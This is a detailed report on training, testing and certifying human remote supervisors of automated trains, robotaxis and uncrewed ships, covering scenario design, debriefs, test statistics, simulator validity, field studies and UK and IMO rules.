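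The argument for preparing pilots for unlisted faults also applies to remote supervisors. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argued that "if this happens, do that" checklists become brittle as aircraft grow more complex, because nobody can list every state the system might reach. They expected the same problem for everyone who relies on increasingly autonomous systems.

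Pilots may also need help in the first few seconds after an event startles or surprises them. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018), in *Startle Effect Management*, developed a simple technique for this with the airline KLM. A remote supervisor is more likely to be confused about what she is looking at than frightened. Her equivalent might be a fixed routine of checking the location, the speed and the time on the picture before she answers anything.

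### Building an exercise around one false belief

Suppose a supervisor at a desk watches three driverless trains that use laser scanners to detect obstacles. Her trainers have noticed that some supervisors believe a camera picture of an empty track proves the scanner has made a mistake, which is wrong because the picture may be late. The exercise should replace that belief with a statement the engineers have confirmed: "The picture shows the track at the time stamped on it. If that time is old, I don't know whether the track is clear now."

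The trainers then choose the cues. In this exercise, the speed display reads zero while the picture still shows the train moving, and the time stamp is 12 seconds behind the clock. Both cues must also exist on the live screen.

In this exercise, steam from a drain causes a false scanner reading while a congested data link delays the picture. Trainers should base the length of the delay on their own railway's records. The longest delay in the NS trial was 1.2 seconds, so 12 seconds would be a poor choice for that link unless the engineers knew it could happen.

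In a second version, the obstacle is real. A child is crouching beside an equipment cabinet. The scanner detects her there, but the compressed picture does not show her clearly. She then steps onto the track.

Before the run, the instructor explains what each answer does. After a "Yes", the train moves off at 10 km/h and ignores the reported object for the next 100 metres. "No" and "Cannot tell" both keep it stationary. The trainee also knows that she can open a less detailed picture that is under a second old, but she doesn't know that the exercise is about delay.

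This is a compromise between explaining before practice and explaining after it. Kieras and Bovair's participants studied the machine before they practised, while the pilots in the Dutch experiment attempted each fault first. A remote supervisor needs some facts in advance to reason from, but if the instructor also reveals the cause of the stop, she has nothing left to work out.

| Time from the stop | At the train | On the trainee's screen | What the instructor watches for |
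|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes before | All three trains run normally | A few ordinary requests | Whether she checks the time stamp when nothing is wrong |
| 20 seconds before | The scanner reports an object and the train brakes from 60 km/h | An obstacle alert, with a picture that looks normal | Whether she opens the right camera |
| 0:00 | The train stops about 60 metres from the object | The speed reads zero, but the picture is still moving | Whether she notices the mismatch |
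| 0:10 | False obstacle: steam keeps drifting. Real obstacle: the child steps onto the track | No visible change | |
| 0:12 | | The picture comes to rest and shows an empty track | Whether she reads the time stamp |
| 0:15 | The train requests an answer | "Is the track clear?" Yes, No or Cannot tell | Whether she opens the current picture before answering |
| 0:20 | Another train requests permission to close its doors | A second prompt | Which train she deals with first, and why |
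| 0:22 | | Real obstacle: the child appears in the delayed picture | Whether she stops a train that she has already allowed to move |
| 1:00 | | The traffic controller telephones about a train waiting behind | Whether she says that her main picture is late |
| 3:00 | The following train has to stop in a tunnel | The run ends | Whether she has resolved the stop |

The three-minute limit comes from the train behind, so the trainee has a reason to act but enough time to check. Trainers sometimes set a limit to fit the course timetable instead, which can teach people to rush a decision that could safely wait in real operation.

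When the obstacle is false, a good trainee opens the current picture, watches the track for about 20 seconds, allows the train to move and keeps watching as it creeps forward. She may telephone the controller first. When the obstacle is real, she answers "No", sounds the horn and asks the controller to stop traffic on the neighbouring track. She fails either version if she answers "Yes" from the delayed picture alone, even when the obstacle is steam and no harm results, because scoring only the outcome would reward guessing.

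### Planning for wrong answers

Wilkinson and Corbett (2016), in *The use of simulators for on and off-shore training*, recommend identifying the incorrect routes through a simulation as well as the correct one. They warn that this can be slow and expensive for a complex system, but it gives trainees more room to learn by trial and error. Their advice is based on experience with control rooms and drilling crews, not a trial.

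In the train exercise, the most serious mistake is to answer "Yes" immediately when the child is there. If the trainee answers at 0:16 and the train starts two seconds later, it would reach the child at about 0:42. The child appears in the delayed picture at 0:22, so a trainee who is still watching the picture has time to stop the train. If she has turned to the other train's doors, the instructor ends the run before the train reaches the child.

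The trainee might also answer "No" when the track is clear and then forget the train, or wait indefinitely for the main picture to update. The simulator has to respond sensibly to each of these. For example, the controller could telephone again, and the following train could stop in the tunnel.

The instructor should stay silent during the run and give any help through someone who would be there in service. If the trainee is still stuck after two minutes, for example, the controller can ask her whether her picture is live. The instructor records this as help, because in service a controller may not think to ask. Pausing the simulation to explain the delay would give her the answer.

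The trainers need at least four versions of the scenario, combining a real or false obstacle with a late or current picture. If they used only two, and the obstacle was real only when the picture was late, trainees could learn to answer "No" whenever they saw an old time stamp. The trainers should also vary the place, the object and the length of the delay. With these versions, someone who always answers "Yes" would pass only when the obstacle was false and the picture current, and someone who always answers "No" would delay trains unnecessarily.

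### The debrief

A trainee can perform better after a debrief and still hold the false belief behind her mistake. Suppose she answered "Yes" too early, and the instructor tells her to open the less detailed picture first next time. She does, and passes the next run. But she may have concluded that the less detailed picture shows obstacles better, when the actual problem was that the detailed picture was delayed. The following week, she must say whether the doors of a train at a platform are clear. She answers from the detailed picture, which is 15 seconds old, because nobody told her to open the other one for doors.

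To find out what the trainee believed, the instructor has to ask before correcting her. "What did you think the scanner had seen?" is a better first question than "Why didn't you check?", which may make her defensive. The instructor can then ask how old the picture was when she answered. This is worth asking even after a good run, because a slow trainee may see the child at 0:22 and answer correctly without noticing the delay.

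Next, the instructor replays the run, showing what the trainee saw beside a picture of the track at that moment. Playback is an established feature of training simulators, and the side-by-side view makes the 12-second gap easy to see. At the end, the trainee predicts what would happen in a new scene, such as the platform with the late picture, and explains her prediction. If she gets it wrong, the instructor has found the false belief and still has time to run another version.

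The evidence for simulator training in general is too weak to show exactly how a debrief should be run. Homlong, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Learning*, reviewed training in shipping, medicine, aviation, the military and industrial plants, and found no study that directly measured a reduction in risk. Many of the studies were small, and much of the evidence came from trainees' self-assessments.

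### Quiet periods and combined faults

How much uneventful time a scenario needs depends on the job. Someone who monitors a ship all night has to notice a change after hours of nothing happening, so some of her sessions should be long, and a few should contain no fault. Otherwise she learns to expect a fault in every session and waits for it. A robotaxi agent who connects only when a car requests help needs less uneventful time. She needs a long run of ordinary requests with an abnormal one among them.

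Long sessions are expensive, so trainers can first teach the response in short exercises packed with faults, then test whether trainees notice the same faults during a normal workload. Trainers should be open that the short exercises contain far more failures than real service.

Trainees learn more easily from single faults because they can see what each one causes. Practising single faults may also prepare them for combined faults. In the Dutch experiment, pilots practised engine and rudder failures separately, and most of those whose practice was unpredictable then managed both together. Trainers can save combined exercises for faults with a common cause, or for cases where one fault hides another, as the delayed video hides the child.

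### How many vehicles to watch

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied how information about each vehicle affects the person watching a small fleet. Twenty-four people acted as remote operators and watched videos from three, five, seven and nine automated cars, for 15 minutes each. They had to decide which stopped cars needed help. Each car had a timer showing how long it had been stationary and a message giving the reason. A coloured border normally turned amber after ten seconds to show that the car had stopped, but probably only briefly.

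In each session, one car made a long final stop without the amber border. People intervened more often without the border, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to overlook more cars that needed help. They concluded that the border reassures operators and reduces their urge to act.

Participants may also have intervened because they suspected a fault, which would have been sensible. They had learned that a green border meant the car was not stationary, but the border stayed green while the car was plainly standing still. The stop without an amber border also always came last, so participants' behaviour may have changed during the session for other reasons.

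The cars' messages had the strongest influence. People helped 92% of the time when a car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on the messages is efficient if they are right, but a company that trains its operators only with accurate messages would strengthen this habit without showing them when to distrust a message. Some exercises therefore need a car that reports a routine stop when it is stuck.

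Trainers should also include long, harmless stops. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (r = 0.83), and stops for passengers getting in or out accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. People could not see whether the passengers were making progress. An exercise in which a passenger slowly loads several suitcases would let trainees practise leaving the car alone, but an interior camera or a message about the door might solve more of the problem.

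The experiment is less helpful for choosing the number of vehicles, because Bogg and Birrell do not break these results down by fleet size. Each car produced a situation meant to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, which works out to one every 200 seconds with three cars and one every 67 seconds with nine. A trainee who moves from three cars to nine therefore has more decisions to make as well as more cars to watch. If she struggles, her instructor can't tell which was too much. It would be better to add vehicles first, keeping the total number of events the same, and then add events.

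The number should also change with the task. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes a project that planned for six ships per operator on the open ocean, fewer in difficult waters and probably one during mooring. These were planning assumptions, not test results. Porathe adds that an operator busy with another ship may need minutes to understand a new situation. Exercises should include that switch by putting a second ship in trouble while the trainee is still busy with the first.

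### Rehearsing with other people

In most sessions, an instructor can play the traffic controller, the bedside nurse or the fire officer. The instructor needs a script in which these people can be busy, mishear or know less than the trainee hopes. In the train exercise, the controller might assume that "I can't see anything on the track" means the track is clear.

Real controllers and emergency services are harder to bring in, but they know things a scriptwriter doesn't, such as which telephone number works at night and who is allowed to stop trains on the neighbouring track. They can sometimes take part without a simulator. Wilkinson and Corbett recommend talking or walking through abnormal situations where a full simulator is unavailable or hard to justify. A railway could settle each person's part this way, then hold an occasional joint exercise at the real desks to test whether the plan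 works under pressure.

### Bad habits from the simulator

Instructors may want trainees to make a mistake on purpose to see its consequences. For example, a trainee might answer "Yes" with a child on the track to learn that the train does move. Some training experts worry that this teaches the wrong action.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested a similar worry with 40 airline pilots. Half flew a simulated plane into a stall, ignoring alarms, and then recovered. The other half started from a paused simulation and had to respond as soon as it began to run. When a gust later caused an unexpected stall, the pilots who had practised ignoring alarms reacted in 2.36 seconds on average, compared with 2.49 for the others. The difference was not significant, and the figures make a harmful delay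 of much more than 0.2 seconds unlikely.

The pilots who had flown into the stalls were also somewhat better at telling real stalls from false alarms, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. But they felt more time pressure in the surprise test. *Negative transfer of training* (2022), an earlier report on the same experiment, suggests that these pilots had become used to stalls that developed at their own pace, and recommends combining both kinds of practice.

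That seems a reasonable approach for remote supervisors too. An instructor can demonstrate the wrong "Yes" in an announced run, then follow it with runs in which the trainee doesn't know what is coming. This calls for some caution with beginners, because the pilots had years of practice at responding to alarms, while a new supervisor may have no correct habit to fall back on.

Trainees can pick up other bad habits even when no one asks them to make a mistake. If the fault always comes ten minutes into the session, they relax until then. Instructors who choose scenarios mainly from their own experience can also "hardwire" trainees, in Wilkinson and Corbett's word, into a fixed set of responses. Wilkinson and Corbett suggest collecting near misses, including events that operators handled well, to give instructors a wider and more realistic choice of scenarios.

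Exercises in which every alarm is genuine create a different problem, because trainees never have to decide whether to believe one. Adding obviously false alarms would not help much, because genuine alarms can look false too. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the generators on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, the generators shut down in a storm off the Norwegian coast, and the ship, with 1,373 people on board, drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground. Drawing on an interim report and press coverage, Porathe suggests that the oil level probably was too low and that the oil triggered the alarms as it sloshed about.

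A shore operator could practise this case in an hour if the trainers put the morning's alarms in the log she takes over at the start of her shift. In one version, the oil is low and bad weather is ahead, so she should have someone investigate while the ship is still in sheltered water. In another, a loose sensor produces the same 18 alarms, and the oil readings from the other sensors stay normal.

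## Testing operators and moving them to live service

A shore operator who has worked through the *Viking Sky* alarms in a simulator will probably recognise them if they recur. Before she takes charge of a ship, her trainers also need to know how she handles faults she has never seen, and whether she can avoid intervening when nothing is wrong. A test with new faults and plenty of normal cases can check both, but most tests are too short to reveal anything except a serious weakness.

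### What a readiness test should contain

Trainers need to reserve some faults for the test. A reserved fault can be a new version of something familiar, such as steam for a trainee who has practised with smoke, or it can have a cause the trainee has never met. Trainers should score these two kinds separately. The Dutch pilots whose practice was unpredictable coped well with a new combination of engine and rudder trouble but no better than the others with a faulty airspeed display, and a single mark would have hidden that difference. Trainees also talk to one another, so trainers have to replace the reserved faults regularly.

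In some scenes, the examiner should stop the exercise before the trainee acts and ask her to predict what the automation will do next. Other scenes should run without interruption so the examiner can see what she checks unprompted.

Trainees can also say aloud what they see and intend to do, as Vay's remote drivers do for the safety driver in the car. In *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), Hans and Adamy looked more closely at the errors of the 25 trainees in Las Vegas. Those with less than 200 km of experience braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light 27 times. In 25 of these cases they had already called out the sign or light, so they needed practice with braking rather than looking. A record of late braking alone would not have distinguished their problem from that of the NS driver who announced a red signal as yellow.

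The test must also count needless interventions. Suppose two operators each handle ten faulty cases and ten normal ones. The lower half of the table applies their results to 1,000 cases in service, ten of them faulty.

| Invented figures | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in 10 faulty test cases | 9 | 8 |
| Interventions in 10 normal test cases | 5 | 1 |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.3 | 2.1 |
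| Faults caught in service, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Needless interventions in service, out of 990 | 495 | 99 |

Operator A would rank higher if only missed faults counted. In service she would catch one more fault than Operator B, but she would also intervene needlessly 396 more times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a needless intervention.

The forecast is unreliable because half of the test's cases were faulty and the test was small. Operators who notice how common faults are will intervene more readily than they would at work, so a realistic test needs many more normal cases. The operators' results on the faulty cases differed by only one case, and even the gap between five and one needless interventions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14 on Fisher's exact test).

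### How little a short test proves

Ten correct responses out of ten look convincing, but an operator who fails 26% of the time would still manage them about once in 20 tests. If p is her true failure rate, the chance of n correct responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten responses without an error, the limit p is 26%. An operator needs 59 responses without an error to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If the examiner allows one error, the operator needs 93 responses to bring the limit below 5%.

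Some training programmes require much less. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people steered a robot remotely. Their training ended once they had completed four of five short scenarios, which took about ten minutes, and nobody needed more. Someone who fails half the time has a 19% chance of passing this test at the first attempt. That standard is acceptable for preparing volunteers for an experiment but would be a poor basis for putting someone in charge of a train.

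A long test that allows no errors rejects many good operators. An operator who fails only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 cases. Allowing retakes makes it easier for weak operators to pass. The operator who fails 26% of the time has a 14% chance of getting all ten cases right in at least one of three attempts.

Whether testing 59 cases is practical depends on the job. A robotaxi agent who takes 20 seconds to answer each question could finish all 59 in 20 minutes. The train exercise with the delayed picture lasts 23 minutes, including its quiet period, so 59 runs would take almost 23 hours.

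These calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the work. Ten scenes with a school bus are not independent if one belief, such as "the car will check again before it moves", decides an operator's answer in all of them. The operator may also work out the answer on the third scene and then get the rest right. If the examiner picks mostly clear pictures, the result applies mainly to clear pictures. A varied set of 20 scenes can therefore be more informative than 60 versions of the same one, even though 60 trials would count as stronger evidence under the formula.

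A single wrong prediction about what the car does after "No" on a short test is enough to send a trainee back for more practice, whatever her overall score. Companies can also combine results from many trainees to assess the course. If 30 people each answer ten independent questions without an error, the average failure rate for people trained this way is probably below 1%. The course may then be good, but any one of the 30 could still be much worse than average.

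### Checking that the simulator measures the right skill

A simulator score helps decide who is ready for live service only if people who score higher also do the real job better. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* (Harris, Bird and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for this. A simulation has face validity if users find it realistic. It has construct validity if it represents the real task well enough to tell experts from novices and to detect improvement with practice. It has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. The paper is mainly about virtual reality for physical skills such as surgery and sport, but it suggests that the principles apply more widely.

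Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to measure and the least useful. Trainees who find a simulator ridiculous may refuse to take it seriously, so their opinion affects whether a company can use it. But Harris and colleagues think face validity probably doesn't correlate with learning.

Rising scores in practice scenarios don't prove that skills transfer to real work, because a trainee may have learned where the instructor tends to place faults or which menu opens fastest. To show transfer, trainers have to compare people who had the practice with people who did not, either on the real work or on tasks much closer to it than the practice scenarios.

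Comparing experts with novices is a common way to test construct validity. Harris and colleagues describe a surgical simulator in which experienced surgeons removed more tissue than novices, and the novices improved with practice. The method is weaker for remote supervision. Experienced robotaxi agents find the right camera faster than beginners, so they would score higher even in a simulator whose car never made a real car's mistakes. A more revealing study would give a random half of a group of experienced agents the engineers' note on how the car behaves in flooded lanes. If the simulator test measures knowledge of the automation, that half should do better on the flood scenes and about the same on everything else.

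Trainers can also compare operators' gaze in the simulator and in live service. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which expert surgeons made shorter and more frequent glances during a real operation than in virtual reality, perhaps because the operating theatre was noisier and more stressful. This comparison is easy at a remote desk because the screens are the same in training and in service. If operators look calmly at the picture in the simulator but switch rapidly between screens at work, the exercises are probably too quiet.

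Testing predictive validity means checking whether simulator scores predict performance on the job, which is difficult when only those who pass are allowed to start. The weakest trainees drop out of the comparison, and the remaining scores may be too similar to predict anything. A period of supervised live work partly avoids this problem, because trainers can admit people with a wide range of simulator scores, provided that someone can correct their mistakes at once. Trainers can then check whether low scorers need more corrections. This takes a fair number of people, since with 25 trainees a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

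### The NS route: three coached runs

NS put newcomers on a real main line after very little preparation. Braakman and colleagues sent each driver a written briefing two working days before the test but set aside no working time for reading it, which they later thought might have been a mistake. On the day, a trainer spent 30 minutes with the driver at the desk, before it was connected to the train, explaining the cameras, the missing functions and what to do if the network failed. The driver then tried the cameras with the train standing still, and spoke to the safety driver on board.

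Three runs of about ten minutes followed, with another ten minutes after each. In the first, the trainer coached constantly. In the second, he helped only when something went wrong. In the third, he spoke only if safety required it and wrote down his comments for afterwards.

Withdrawing help in this way is sensible, because the silent run shows what a driver does unaided. But the course had no pass mark, and half an hour of driving is too short to reveal rare mistakes. NS could accept these limits because there were test drivers in the cab and every participant had driven trains independently for at least a year, so the course only had to teach them to use the desk. Even so, Braakman and colleagues believed that the short training, the design of the desk and the brevity of the study all contributed to the drivers' trouble with speed, distance and signals.

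NS left three parts of the training for later courses: incident management, practice in agreeing with a traffic controller on which train they are discussing and exactly where it is, and lessons from errors that operators had made or could make.

### The Las Vegas route: hundreds of supervised kilometres

Vay's remote drivers train for much longer. They take theory classes and drive on private ground until they can control the car and are used to the manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. They then drive on public roads with a safety driver and learn the busy junctions and places with a weak network signal in the area where they will work.

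Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, followed 14 remote drivers over 24,221 km. The drivers' "efficiency", measured in kilometres driven per minute, rose markedly over the first 300 km of experience and levelled off at 0.35 to 0.42 km per minute from about 400 km.

That is an average speed of 21 to 25 km/h. A driver can raise it by driving faster, but only as far as traffic lights and a limit of 35 miles an hour allow. The plateau may therefore have occurred because traffic held drivers back rather than because they stopped learning. Sharp braking, acceleration and steering generally became less common up to about 600 km, then increased slightly between 800 and 1,000 km. These are also imperfect measures of readiness. In their earlier paper on the Las Vegas drivers, Hans and Adamy found more hard acceleration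 among experienced drivers and thought it might reflect greater control.

Safety drivers' interventions are closer to what a company needs to know. They dropped steeply early on, but the group of drivers also changed as experience grew. All 25 trainees contributed data below 200 km, 18 between 200 and 500 km, and only 16 between 500 and 800 km. If the weaker drivers left, the average would improve even if nobody learned anything. Hans and Adamy could check this by following the same 16 people from their first kilometre.

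They also concluded that progress slowed after 400 to 500 km, but their percentages suggest that late responses to other road users or obstacles may have kept declining. Safety drivers intervened because of such responses about once every 84 km among trainees with less than 200 km of experience, once every 366 km in the middle group and once every 933 km in the most experienced group. The last figure is based on only five interventions, so it could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat 400 km as the end of training.

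Hans, Walter and Adamy also compared three ways of preparing drivers for a particular area:

| Training route | What drivers learned about the area | Main result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training only | Nothing specific | One sharp left steering movement every 19 km, against 110 km for drivers with either kind of local training | Their area had 1,767 km of streets, and the comparison group's had 9 km |
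| Detailed local training | Each section of road, including worst cases | Less frequent and gentler braking than with scenario training | Drivers with over 500 km of experience covered 77% of the distance |
| Scenario-based local training | Typical situations in the area | More frequent and more variable braking | Drivers with over 500 km of experience covered only 9% of the distance |

The comparison between detailed and scenario-based training is almost no help in choosing a course, because one group were experienced drivers and the other were beginners. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that experience may explain part of the difference, but still recommend a mixture, with scenarios for most streets and detailed training for difficult places such as the Las Vegas Strip. This plan is reasonable but needs a proper trial.

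The advantage of local training over none is more interesting, because those two groups had similar experience. But the 13 locally trained drivers covered 1,833 km in an area with 9 km of streets, enough for each to drive the whole area about 16 times. They may have steered more smoothly because they knew every bend, or because their streets had fewer awkward ones. Hans and colleagues argue that the large distance evens out such differences, but driving the same streets repeatedly does not make them more like the rest of the city. Some of the steering figures must also be wrong, because the paper gives the trained drivers' median sharp left movement as 1.63 m/s² but counted only movements above 2.9 m/s² as sharp.

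Drivers were not randomly assigned to these routes, and the researchers did not measure stress, workload or situation awareness. Hans and Walter worked in Vay's safety department, and Vay supported the study. Because Vay runs a commercial service in Las Vegas without safety drivers, it has an interest in showing that its training works, though outsiders could hardly have obtained such data without its help.

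The two papers support a few hundred kilometres of supervised driving as a starting point for ordinary traffic, but drivers varied so much that a fixed distance would release some too early and hold others back. Each driver's own record is a better guide, but it has the same weakness as a short test, because a driver who completes 300 km without an intervention could still have a true rate of one every 100 km. The record also gives little evidence of how the driver would handle lost connections or automation faults, which need separate tests whatever certificate the driver holds.

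An experienced colleague could back up a trainee robotaxi agent who only answers the car's questions, as a safety driver backs up an automated car. Both would see the same pictures and answer the same real requests, but the car would receive only the colleague's replies. Trainers could compare the two sets of answers, then let the trainee's go to the car for a few kinds of request while the colleague could still stop the car. This would protect the public only if the colleague could react before the car moved.

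### Skill decay and refresher training

Operators start to lose rarely used skills as soon as the course ends, while everyday requests maintain their other skills. A yearly course that gives both kinds equal time would waste much of that time on skills operators already practise at work.

There is little evidence for any particular interval. Participants in Zeng and colleagues' resuscitation trials lost knowledge within three months, which is a reason not to leave a year between sessions on rare emergencies. But recalling how to resuscitate a patient differs from recalling what a car does when a question goes unanswered. Kieras and Bovair retested people after only a week, and neither NS nor Vay retested remote drivers after a long break.

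Vay's data weakly suggest that frequent practice helps beginners. During the first 200 km, drivers who covered more kilometres per day were also more efficient (correlation 0.57), partly because faster drivers cover more kilometres in the same time. The correlation between efficiency and minutes driven per day (0.42) is better evidence, although the company may have given its better drivers more work.

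A company can find a suitable interval between refreshers by testing different groups of operators after different delays. The groups have to be separate because a test is also practice, so someone tested at three months will do better at six than they would have otherwise. In an invented example, operators answer 96% of rare cases correctly straight after training, 93% after three months and 85% after six. If the company requires 90%, it should schedule refreshers every three months until it has results for the months between. To distinguish 93% from 85% reliably, a real study would need about 240 independent answers from each group, or ten each from 24 operators.

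Until such results exist, short, frequent exercises seem better than an annual day in an expensive simulator. The advantage of realistic manikins mostly faded with time, so a company would probably gain more from extra practice than from a more realistic simulator. The exercises should include unannounced faults that the operator hasn't seen since her course.

An operator returning from long leave should take a refresher even if her next one isn't due, because she may have missed several software updates, and her outdated knowledge could be worse than none.

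### Turning live incidents into training

After an incident, investigators need a record of what the operator was working with, including the delayed and compressed video, the wording of the question she was asked, the other requests in her queue and the software version. A clean recording from the car would make her mistake look less excusable than it was.

Investigators can then find out whether other operators would make the same mistake. In the Austin case, Waymo could show the agent's view to 20 colleagues, mixed in with views of other buses so that nobody recognises the incident. If most of them also answered "No", the picture or the question would probably be the cause, and retraining one agent would not help. If four or five answered "No", a shared false belief would be plausible, and their explanations could reveal it. If all 20 answered "Yes", investigators should look at what was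 different for that agent, such as a frozen picture or an accidental press of the wrong button. Even with that result, as many as 14% of agents in general might make the error.

When a false belief causes an incident, trainers should add the correct statement to the list of what operators must know, then write several exercises in which the same belief leads to different mistakes. JR East found that rehearsing only the last incident is not enough. To check whether the belief has gone, trainers can test operators a few months later with a scene that looks nothing like the original.

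Incidents reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so companies should also review a random sample of ordinary answers to find errors that did no harm. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of roughly 300, the overall error rate is probably below 1%. The sample would contain hardly any rare events, so reviewers should select those separately.

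## What rules and standards require

No federal rule requires an American robotaxi company to review its agents' answers or to test the agents before they start work. Shipping regulators have written much more about remote operators, but their most detailed documents are voluntary. Anyone approving a programme therefore needs to know which demands are legally binding. Most of these documents also leave the hardest decisions about a simulator to the company that buys it.

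### The UK framework for remote ship operators

In June 2025 the UK's shipping regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, published the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), a voluntary scheme for people who keep watch over uncrewed vessels from a centre on shore. The Agency intends to review and amend it as training providers try it out, so an approver should check for a newer version before relying on any detail.

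An earlier guidance note, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024), applies in the meantime. Owners of remotely operated vessels certified under the third edition of the Workboat Code should use it to decide whether their operators are qualified. Although *MGN 703* is guidance, it refers to "requirements" that still apply to these vessels, so an owner would be unwise to treat it as optional.

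Courses can also gain recognition against MGN 703. Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026) describes one that the Agency assessed while it was being taught in Plymouth. The recognition applies only to the Plymouth course, so an employer should check where a trainee took the course as well as who ran it.

When a company applies for a safe manning document, which sets out the staff a ship needs, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency may take the framework into account even if the company never joins the pilot.

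The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) divides training for remote vessel operators into three phases. Candidates need a recognised maritime certificate to enrol. The first phase is a course of at least 40 contact hours over at least five days, for operators who keep watch. The second is at least 120 hours on watch in a working centre, over at least 15 days, during which they also complete a book of tasks. The third is another course of at least 40 hours, for those who will take management roles. Operators then update their training every five years. The company must separately train them on its own procedures, centre and vessels before they go on watch.

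The 120 hours will teach trainees routine work but give them little experience of abnormal situations. At an illustrative rate of one radar failure per 1,000 hours of watchkeeping, about 11% of trainees would see one. Trainees must also take part in drills during this phase, which could fill the gap if the centre runs good ones.

Five years is a long time between updates, given that the resuscitation trainees in Zeng and colleagues' review had forgotten a good deal after three months. An operator could also meet the five-year rule while their knowledge of the navigation software was several versions out of date.

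### What the UK simulator list includes

Training providers must include simulation or practical exercises "where appropriate". Exercises with a real vessel can count, so providers don't have to use a simulator. They must also say what percentage of the course is practical or simulated, but the descriptor sets no minimum.

If a provider uses a simulator, it must have 19 capabilities, including a realistic control centre, radar, electronic charts, steering and an emergency stop. The simulator must also reproduce emergencies, failures on the ship and in the centre, and a deteriorating connection, with its effects on both the ship and the centre. These requirements are sensible because a simulator built for onboard crews may not include a data link.

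None of the 19 items covers how the ship's own navigation software behaves. A bad plan from that software might count as a failure of the ship's systems, but a training provider could cover that item with an engine fault instead. The software is probably left out because the courses are meant to teach direct remote control of vessels. A company whose operators mostly watch a ship steer itself would have to add training on the software's good and bad decisions.

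The Maritime and Coastguard Agency sets its most precise requirements for the simulator features that matter least. It requires each trainee's screen to measure at least 19 inches, but it gives no figure for the delay or compression of the picture. The simulator must be able to degrade the connection, but the provider decides how much, so trainees might see a slightly blurred picture and never one that is several seconds old.

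One recommendation is to run all exercises in real time, so that trainees get a realistic sense of the job. This gives up one of the main advantages of a simple simulator, the ability to skip the waiting. A provider can recover some of that advantage by starting an exercise shortly before the fault and running it at normal speed from there.

Instructors must also brief trainees on clear objectives before each exercise. If the objective is "respond to a failed radar", the trainee no longer has to notice the failure. The Dutch pilots who knew what was coming did much worse in the later test. "Keep the ship clear of other traffic" is an equally clear objective that doesn't reveal the failure.

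The descriptor's emergency checklists are a good source of scenarios, particularly for events in the centre itself, which a trainer would probably miss by listing only what can go wrong at sea. One covers a medical emergency at the control position. Colleagues raise the alarm, call for help, and then check whether enough people remain to run the vessel safely. If not, they put it into a safe state and transfer control to a back-up centre. The person who knew the most about the ship may be unconscious, so whoever takes over has to work out its situation from the screens.

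The checklists are generic, and providers must adapt them to their own equipment. Nobody should use them as they stand on a commercial vessel.

### How UK trainees show competence

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* list what operators must know or do and how an assessor can check it. One row comes close to testing the operator's mental model, because it requires the operator to explain what an automated system can and cannot do and to recognise when to intervene. Other rows cover doubtful information, degraded connections and the loss of control systems.

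The requirements for proving these competences are weak, because for each one the assessor can accept evidence from any one or more of four sources: an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. An operator could therefore show in a written examination that she knows what to do about a lost connection without ever having dealt with one. The same four options apply to switching between data links, even though that is a manual task.

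The Maritime and Coastguard Agency also says that the assessment method should suit the competence. An approver can use this to refuse a written test for switching links. For practical assessments, providers must give instructors a time limit and pass and fail criteria, and keep evidence for audits. But the quality of the test still depends on those criteria. For the row on intervention, the assessor should include cases in which the automation is right, because otherwise an operator who always takes over could appear competent.

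Shipping companies may also come across ST-0324, a standard for the competence of remote operators. It is published by DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships. Such a standard is not law by itself, so a company has to find out whether the flag state, an insurer or a customer requires it, and in which edition.

### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in 2026, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), and to the centres that operate them. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

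Remote operators should be qualified at least to the level of the STCW Convention, the international agreement on training and watchkeeping for seafarers. They also need extra training in remote operations, followed by an evaluation, and enough knowledge of the centre's and the ship's systems to operate them safely. The chapter on training does not specify any simulator, level of fidelity or number of hours.

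The code covers emergency practice in general terms. Where a ship has both a crew and a remote centre, they should train together for emergencies and system failures. The ship's mandatory drills should extend to the centre "as appropriate". A company could read this phrase as permission to do very little, so an approver should ask which drills the centre joins and why it skips the others.

Other provisions in IMO's code are not about training but could be used to design exercises. Under the code, operators should have enough time to understand the situation before they take over a watch, much as Bainbridge's process operators came in early to get a feel for the plant. Abnormal situations that involve more than one ship should count as alarms, and an operator should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. Trainees could practise this by handing over a ship in trouble while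 a second one needs their attention.

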